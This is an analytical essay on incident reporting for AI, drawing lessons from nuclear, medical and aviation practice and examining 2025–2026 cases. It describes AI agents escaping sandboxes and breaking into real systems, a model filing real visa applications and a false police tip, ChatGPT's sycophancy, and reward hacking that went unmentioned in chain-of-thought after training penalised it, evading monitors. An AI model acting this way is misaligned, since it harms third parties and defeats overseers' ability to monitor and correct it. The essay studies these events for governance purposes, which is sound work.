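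The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish its inspection results because it believes secrecy encourages candour. The regulator may read the reports but does not review them in detail. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) records the objection that the public can't tell how serious the problems are or whether anyone has fixed them, and suggests that companies publish summaries.

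Reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes partly fill the gap. The commission has long required plants to notify it of emergencies within an hour and of certain less serious events within four or eight hours, and it posts these notices online. For many events, the plant must also file a written account of the causes and corrective actions within 60 days, which the commission publishes with the plant's name. The public can therefore learn that a pump failed at a particular plant, but not what other operators think of the people who run the plant.

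The commission judged that INPO appeared to have helped the industry. Regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to INPO. INPO had been inspecting American plants for some twenty years when, in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, names Davis-Besse among the plants that developed severe safety problems because managers ignored or punished workers who raised concerns.

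Compulsory reporting to a regulator is also of little use if nobody checks the reports against the plant they describe. The National Research Council notes that TEPCO, the company that ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. Japanese investigators later found that the regulator had been too close to the company to supervise it properly.

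### Telling patients about medical errors

Doctors and nurses mostly report errors to their own hospital. In the United States, a 2005 law lets hospitals share these reports with outside patient safety organisations, which pool them and look for patterns. The law keeps this material confidential and out of most lawsuits, although the patient's ordinary medical records can still be used as evidence.

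Even so, staff leave most harm unreported. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's inspector general checked whether hospitals' reporting systems had captured cases of harm that reviewers found in patients' records. They had captured about 14%. In roughly three-fifths of all the cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report, so fear of punishment was apparently not the main reason. Legal protection doesn't help staff recognise such events. In a 2025 follow-up, the inspector general found that hospitals were still failing to capture about half of such harm.

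Some hospitals also disclose errors to the patient. The University of Michigan's health system began doing so in 2001. It investigated injuries and told patients what it had found. It apologised and offered compensation where its care had been at fault, and defended itself where it believed the care had been sound. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares claims from before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

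| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The cost of compensating patients also fell by more than half. Hospital lawyers had long feared that admitting errors would bring a flood of claims, and these results are good evidence that this didn't happen at Michigan. They are weaker evidence that disclosure caused the fall, because the study had no comparison group of other hospitals and malpractice claims were declining across the state in the later years. The health system also employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance company, so it could make an offer without first negotiating with several insurers. The study counted claims rather than injuries, so it provides little evidence about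 whether patients became safer.

Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later found more modest effects when they compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with other hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. This suggests that hospitals can afford disclosure, which is a weaker claim than the one people often draw from Michigan.

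Apology laws have had worse results. Most American states have passed one, typically to stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, examined eight years of claims from a large malpractice insurer. For surgeons, the laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or the average payment, but for doctors who did not regularly operate, they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. One plausible explanation is that a patient usually knows when surgery has gone badly but may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology. The laws also do not require the doctor to investigate or offer compensation, both of which Michigan did.

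An AI developer that discloses a break-in nobody had noticed is closer to the doctor with the missed diagnosis than to the surgeon. Even if the developer's statement could not be used in court, the victim would still learn from it that they had grounds to sue.

### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and quick to change. Hatz replies that learning why a policy would not transfer is itself useful. That seems right for incident disclosure, where the same feature of AI can help one borrowed practice and undermine another.

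Probably the most awkward difference is that AI developers have no agreed measure of exposure. Airlines can divide accidents by flights or flight hours, and the Michigan researchers could divide claims by patient encounters. AI developers could count conversations, hours of agent activity or actions taken, but an hour of answering homework questions is hardly comparable with an hour of security testing. Without an agreed measure, nobody can tell whether a rise in reported incidents comes from worse models or more use.

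Bommasani and colleagues think existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that an AI reporting system uncovered, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. But the FAA had the powers it needed in Washington, so powers alone would not be enough.

| Feature of AI | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies develop the leading models | Peer inspection on INPO's pattern is practical, and one company's accident can harm the others' reputations | Removing names may not hide which company filed a report, and fierce competitors have more to lose by opening their doors to each other |
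| Products change within weeks or months | Quick alerts, like those NASA sends | Inspections every two years and investigations lasting a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model |
| Outsiders cannot inspect the failure | A duty to give an independent investigator all relevant information | Wreckage and standard flight recorders, since the developer decides what its systems log and holds the records itself |
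| No settled measure of exposure | Learning from single cases, and agreeing on what counts as a near miss | Accident rates that allow fair comparison between companies or years |
| Engineers need no licence from a regulator | A confidential channel to a body that cannot punish them | Immunity from licence suspension as a reward for reporting, because the threat comes from employers and lawsuits |
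| Some victims are known and others are not | Explaining the error and offering compensation to a company that an agent broke into | The same approach for harm spread thinly across millions of users |

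## Deciding what to report, to whom and by when

A pilot reporting to NASA knows roughly which events count and has ten days to send the form. AI developers face several definitions of a reportable event because governments wrote them for different purposes. Most of the events that caused alarm in 2026 probably fall below the legally binding thresholds.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October 2026 guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices are voluntary. Under the guidance, a control incident must involve significant actions that nobody told the agent to take and that breach its operator's limits or oversight. Those limits can be implicit, so an action can qualify even if it broke no written rule. Incidents count whether they happen in development, testing or ordinary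 use. But the definition does not say what makes an action "significant", so a developer could keep its count low by interpreting the word narrowly.

Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that developers can share information with the three agencies about control incidents and about near misses, where the risk of a control incident was foreseeable or imminent.

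US law defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to the target. One occurs when someone, without authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or when someone breaks or threatens to break a law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves machinery it should have left alone, may cause only a control incident. A thief who copies a developer's files causes only a cybersecurity incident. A security team that looks only for intruders could therefore miss a control incident.

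The guidance excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections from control incidents, because an adversary directed the model's actions. A jailbreak is a user's deliberate attempt to get a model past its restrictions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. But the agencies say only that such actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, so an agent that went far beyond the attacker's instructions could presumably still qualify. A developer may also have to report an excluded event under another heading. For example, a prompt injection that exposes a customer's files is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whatever the agent's part in it.

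The flattering version of ChatGPT from April 2025 was not a control incident either. It broke OpenAI's own rules on how its models should behave, but it only replied to people and took no action that weakened a control. Other definitions would include it only if someone could point to harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that covers injury or harm to people's health. If the flattery made a user ill, the case would meet that definition, but someone would have to show that the flattery caused the illness. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged harm and "near harm".

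A failed escape from a sandbox is a near miss if the agent could foreseeably have succeeded. But if the agent got through an inner barrier before an outer one stopped it, it had already compromised a control, and the event looks like a control incident even though the agent never got out. Tests that tempt a model to escape are harder still to classify. California's law, discussed below, excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit. The federal definition has no such exception, so a developer that takes it literally could record control incidents every day from tests that were working as planned. The sensible reading is that these aren't "significant", but then classification depends even more on an undefined word.

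### Why volume forces a severity scale

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to her unnamed sources, these included escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring. The total covered both successful and failed attempts, and both real-world events and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm. The total is therefore not a strict count of incidents, but someone still had to look at each episode to find out which ones were incidents.

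A developer can reach such numbers with a low failure rate. The expected number of events is the number of test runs multiplied by the share in which something goes wrong. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model gave a rate of 1.5% for attempts to escape a sandbox, and Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. For 300,000 runs:

300,000 × 0.015 = 4,500 attempts

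Spending half an hour reviewing each attempt would take an engineer 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The 1.5% comes from adversarial tests in which the model could not complete its task without escaping, so the rate in ordinary tests should be much lower. Even at 0.1%, the same number of runs would produce 300 attempts.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how much work finding incidents can involve. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins that it published in July. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. In them, staff found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company then widened the search to about 481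 million transcripts. Simple software flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

It would be impossible for anyone to report 9.2 million flagged transcripts to a government, or for a government to read them. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend that developers establish criteria and severity scores for both control incidents and near misses, based on the actions the agent took and the impact on systems inside and outside the company. It makes sense to score actions and impact separately, because an agent that defeats three barriers and finds an empty server has done no damage, but the failure of control is as bad as if it had found a hospital's records.

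The agencies leave further work on severity scores for later, so for now each developer grades its own incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Private scales have the same weakness as the "material" test in the US securities rule, because the company decides whether its own incident is serious enough to require disclosure.

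A scale also needs a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. Counting by cause is better for engineers, who have one fault to repair, while counting each occurrence better shows how many people or organisations the fault affected. A report can give both numbers to avoid having to choose between them.

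### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly set the threshold at serious harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most heavily trained AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out its four forms:

- someone gains access to, alters or copies out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authority, and this results in death or injury;
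- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

The law broadly defines catastrophic risk as the danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

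The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not include near misses. The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A separate duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher.

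| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 73 | EU: general-purpose models | White House statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | All AI companies |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, as in California | Serious incident | Serious incident | Incidents involving a company's models |
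| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | "Immediately" |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal government and affected parties |
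| Public or confidential | Exempt from public records requests; the state publishes anonymised summaries | Report to the state, with no duty to publish | Confidential report to the authority | Confidential report to the authority | The White House told Anthropic to inform the public too |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Each member state decides | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specified |
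| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Duty from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 9 October 2026, without a statute behind it |

Based on the published facts, neither California nor New York would have required a report on the four break-ins that Anthropic found. Nobody died or was injured, and the company did not describe a model deceiving it in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before legislators adopted California's definition. The deadlines still differ, so from January 2027 a developer with an incident to report in both states will have to tell New York up to 12 days before it must tell California. Developers will probably plan around the shorter deadline.

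The later dates for Article 73 come from a July 2026 amendment, described that month in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty for general-purpose models matters more to the companies that build chatbots and agents. The Act sets no deadline in days for this duty, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they will comply, does. Its deadlines for a first report match those in Article 73, but it adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. Signatories then send updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day limit comes closer than any other rule in the table to covering a break-in by an agent.

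It is disputed whether these duties apply to a developer's internal tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the break-ins, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. One counterargument is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on somebody else's live server is in the real world. But that provision seems meant for planned trials, and these agents were supposed to stay in a simulation. Another counterargument is that developers also test models they have already released, and an exclusion for the period before release shouldn't apply to those tests. The European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and Reuters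 reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, which may settle the question.

Most other countries have less in place. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

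Even where there is a duty to report, it may be unclear who has it. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic held the transcripts, but the partner presumably knew more about the test environment. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May 2025 meeting of more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

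### What the White House demands

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report control incidents, but Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argued in November that it could plausibly create a reporting regime. Thallam thinks the year's testing failures came from faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them.

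The existing federal demand comes from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump set up in September 2026. On 9 October its leaders gave Axios a statement telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name, and that the statement specified no consequences for companies that failed to comply. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the industry.

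The extent of the Force's power is doubtful. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The Force's statement cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which Trump has called "morally binding". One of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own powers to act against companies, so a developer would be unwise to ignore the statement. But the risk of displeasing him is a much weaker incentive than a law with a deadline and a fine.

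The statement also doesn't define an incident or set a threshold. Read literally, it would require companies to immediately send the government every one of the tens of thousands of episodes they were examining. The Force began to work on the details the following week. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That list is broader than the control incidents in the federal guidance, which appeared a day after the meeting. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules.

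By mid-November, Michael was still working out the reporting protocols with the companies, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. The Force was by then describing the reports as voluntary, and it advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that made them. A developer that had read both announcements could reasonably have wondered whether it was required to report.

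### One disclosure and three delays

The event that prompted the October statement shows how the deadlines work in practice. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but it submitted the real form on the State Department's website instead. It did this once in May 2026 and 19 times in August, producing 20 incomplete visa applications. In July, a model in another test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the events in late September. It told the police in early October and the State Department on Thursday 8 October, then published an account late the next day.

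The time between such an event and the public learning of it consists of three delays. The available dates are approximate, so the table gives ranges.

| | From event to detection | From detection to notification | From notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa application in May | 4 to 5 months | 1 to 2½ weeks | 1 day |
| Visa applications in August | 3 weeks to 2 months | 1 to 2½ weeks | 1 day |
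| False police tip in July | 2 to 3 months | Up to 2½ weeks | About a week or less |

The Philadelphia police said it took roughly two months for the tip to be detected and reported, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time. From the police's point of view this is hardly an excuse, since a false lead wastes detectives' time on the day it arrives. The department had marked this tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but a more convincing one could have sent officers to somebody's door weeks before the company noticed.

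The company's account is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the events with several others, some of which involved models getting round restrictions. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. Anthropic said it did not name the organisations because they had asked it not to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. A State Department official supported the company's account of the impact in the visa case, telling Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. The Super Intelligence Force nevertheless called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent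 use of government and other systems". The two descriptions are compatible, but the events would rank low on a severity scale based on damage and much higher on one based on whose systems the agent had used.

Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident, and this seems right, because nobody had told the model to use the live site and the test's limits were clear enough. It remains unclear whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant". The argument for calling it a cybersecurity incident is weaker, although submitting false applications may well have broken the website's terms of use, which could be enough under the legal definition.

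None of the legal deadlines in the earlier table would have applied, because the events did not reach the thresholds for harm. If a limit had run from when Anthropic found the applications, the company would have missed one of 72 hours but might have met one of 15 days, depending on which day in late September it found them. The Force demanded "immediate" disclosure but did not say from what point the time should be measured. Some time between detection and notification is reasonable, because a developer has to confirm what happened and find somebody at the other organisation who will act on the message. OpenAI's warning to the Australian government went to a general inbox, which suggests that finding the right person is harder than it sounds.

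The State Department was told one day before the public. That was probably enough time for officials to find 20 forms, but not enough to repair a website. Anthropic dealt with this by publishing early and leaving out the names and many of the details. A longer wait would have allowed a fuller account, but it would also have kept the public and other developers uninformed for longer.

Deadlines like these do little to shorten the longest delay, which is the time before the developer notices an incident, because they generally run from the moment it becomes aware. A company that searches its records once a year can comply with all of them and still report an incident eleven months after it happened. The FAA's rule for pilots, under which the ten days can start when the pilot should have known of the violation, would give developers a reason to look sooner. Regulators would then have to decide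 how soon a competent developer should have noticed, which requires some standard for monitoring. The federal guidance makes a start by recommending that developers watch for unexpected activity, check that their monitors work and accept reports from outsiders. In this instance, a police department that had wondered about an odd tip in July would have needed some way to learn that the tip came from an AI model and whom to ask about it.

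## Finding the cause and writing the postmortem

Google's engineers knew the cause of the June 2025 cloud outage within ten minutes. Anthropic took six weeks to correct its first explanation of the break-ins it found in July 2026, and it still could not say which part of the models' training had produced the behaviour.

### Why a model is harder to diagnose than a server

In Google's outage, engineers could find the faulty code and see that bypassing it worked. A language model, however, chooses each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A single answer is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed or that a repair has worked, and investigators have to compare rates of bad answers over many runs.

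Several changes also tend to reach users together. For a routine ChatGPT update, OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. No part of the finished model corresponds to a single adjustment, so engineers can't remove one as they would undo an edit to a program. To find out what an adjustment did, they may have to train another version without it.

A postmortem needs to go further than "the model made a mistake", which fits every incident and suggests no repair. Air crash investigators had the same problem with "pilot error", and aviation now has a scheme that works back from the unsafe act to the conditions at the time, the supervision and the organisation's practices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. It sorts causes into system factors (how the developer built and trained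 the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information the agent had) and cognitive errors. A cognitive error is a failure to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term describes visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are the last step in the chain of causes, so an investigator who finds one still has to work out what produced it.

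### Where to look and what to keep

For a chatbot or agent from a large developer, the search for the cause can cover six layers, from training to the people who approved the release.

| Layer | Example of a fault | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | Training favours answers that please users over accurate ones | Change logs, reward scores, saved earlier versions of the model |
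| System prompt | An edit meant for one topic affects others | Dated versions of the prompt |
| Tools and surrounding software | The command for abandoning a task doesn't work | Every tool call and reply, permissions, error messages |
| Serving infrastructure | Some requests reach wrongly configured servers | Release times, server logs, differences between types of hardware |
| Test coverage | No test measures the behaviour that went wrong | The list of tests, their results and what they left out |
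| Human decisions | Reviewers approve a launch despite warnings | Approvals, written objections, dismissed alerts |

Faults in the first four layers can explain why a model behaved badly, but the behaviour usually reaches people because of human decisions and gaps in test coverage.

An investigator can follow this order only if the developer kept the right records before anyone knew of an incident. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters around the model. These logs would include the system prompt, the user's request, any web page the agent read, each tool call, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Developers should also keep a change log for each version and the exact settings, because nobody can rerun the incident without them.

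Much of the information needed to find an incident's cause is too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report should by default name the model version and the tools, and include the logs with private details removed. The developer would keep the full logs and training records for investigators who asked, and for a severe incident might give them secure access to the model itself. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for this access with EchoLeak, a flaw through which attackers could extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They could tell from public documents that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had recognised them and complied anyway. Those failures may need different repairs.

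Keeping every log is expensive and intrusive, so developers delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. If a customer's agent sent the police a false tip and the complaint arrived two months later, the logs might be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

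### OpenAI's two accounts of the flattering update

In its first post on the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, OpenAI attributed the problem only to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post gave no timeline or test results and did not mention that anyone had doubted the update. Some of the remedies had little to do with the cause. For instance, letting users choose among several personalities would not stop the default one from going wrong again.

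In its longer post of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also seen the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how changes can be harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, each answer's total is:

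(1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × approval

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two adjustments that each add 0.2 to the weight would pass if engineers tested them separately, because the honest answer would still score higher. Together, they would make training favour flattery. OpenAI used more rewards than this example does, and it did not publish their weights.

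Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers were uneasy. Their complaints were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during that testing, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

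The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and users' preferences, and OpenAI had just started rewarding thumbs-ups in training. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI came close to acknowledging this when it admitted that its trials lacked the right signals. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't depend on the same measure of success.

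The explanation is still a hypothesis. OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. It also didn't say how much more flattering the model had become. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promises to list known limitations with each update and to sometimes offer optional early trials, but it is unclear what would count as breaking its promise to improve its tests. The most useful part of the postmortem is probably the admission about the launch, since other developers will also have to decide what to do when their testers' judgments conflict with their metrics.

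### Anthropic's three server faults

Users of Claude also complained of worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to faults in the systems that run Claude, not to its training.

From 5 August, a routing fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

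A configuration error in late August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Around the same time, engineers exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. The fault could make the system discard the most likely next word. They had seen that symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but it had been hiding the compiler fault. The fault was hard to diagnose because its appearance could depend on whether debugging tools were running.

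Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, and deployed the repair for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. One reason for the delay was that its tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small drop in a test score is also hard to distinguish from chance. A model with an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 test questions correctly will score about 800, give or take √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 13 by chance, while a fault that spoils 0.8% of answers lowers the score by at most eight.

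Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints.

Anthropic posted short notices on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), while it worked on the problem. On 12 September it said that it had identified the causes and would publish a postmortem the following week, which it did on 17 September.

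The postmortem is more precise than OpenAI's, partly because servers leave better records than training does. It gives dates and a repair for each fault. It also reports that engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway. It gives the share of affected requests only for the routing fault. It was also easier to publish than OpenAI's, since in this case nobody had released a product despite testers' warnings.

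### When training damages the evidence

Investigators of AI agents depend heavily on the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and training can make it less informative. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the chain of thought. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

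*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

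Google's account also included a comparison, which OpenAI's account of the flattery lacked. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model kept mentioning reward hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning reward hacking, though it comes from one small run. The accident was at most a near miss, and none of the laws described earlier would have required Google to publish it.

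In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a similar error. Several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought. The company didn't name the affected models, which is awkward because its first explanation of the July break-ins relied on what the models involved had written in their reasoning.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

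Anthropic published that explanation in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, a week after it began searching its records. It called the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access, and the models mostly reasoned as if real companies were part of the exercise. Anthropic thought this was arguably reasonable. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real target, but warned that three cases were not a controlled comparison.

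Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported problems in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the break-ins. In nine of 43 runs, the model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain the actions.

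By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as poor operational security, and it listed the questions it had yet to answer. On 9 September it withdrew its July claim about what Claude believed, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When the company tested new monitors that read the chain of thought, they made much the same mistake, missing the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described everything as simulated.

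For the September account, Anthropic still relied mainly on reading the models' actions and written reasoning. It also reran parts of the incidents to test whether that reasoning explained the behaviour, although it was less certain how to interpret the results. Investigators cut off the record of an incident just before a harmful step, changed one piece of evidence and had the model continue many times. Another model judged whether each continuation included the step. If the models had taken the step because they sincerely believed they were in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made the step rarer.

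| Model | What investigators added to the record | Runs that continued against the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 23% |
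| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classed 79% of it as real. During the incident, the model had clearly classed the evidence as real at about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but mostly explained it away in the middle of the task. Only the plain statement made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

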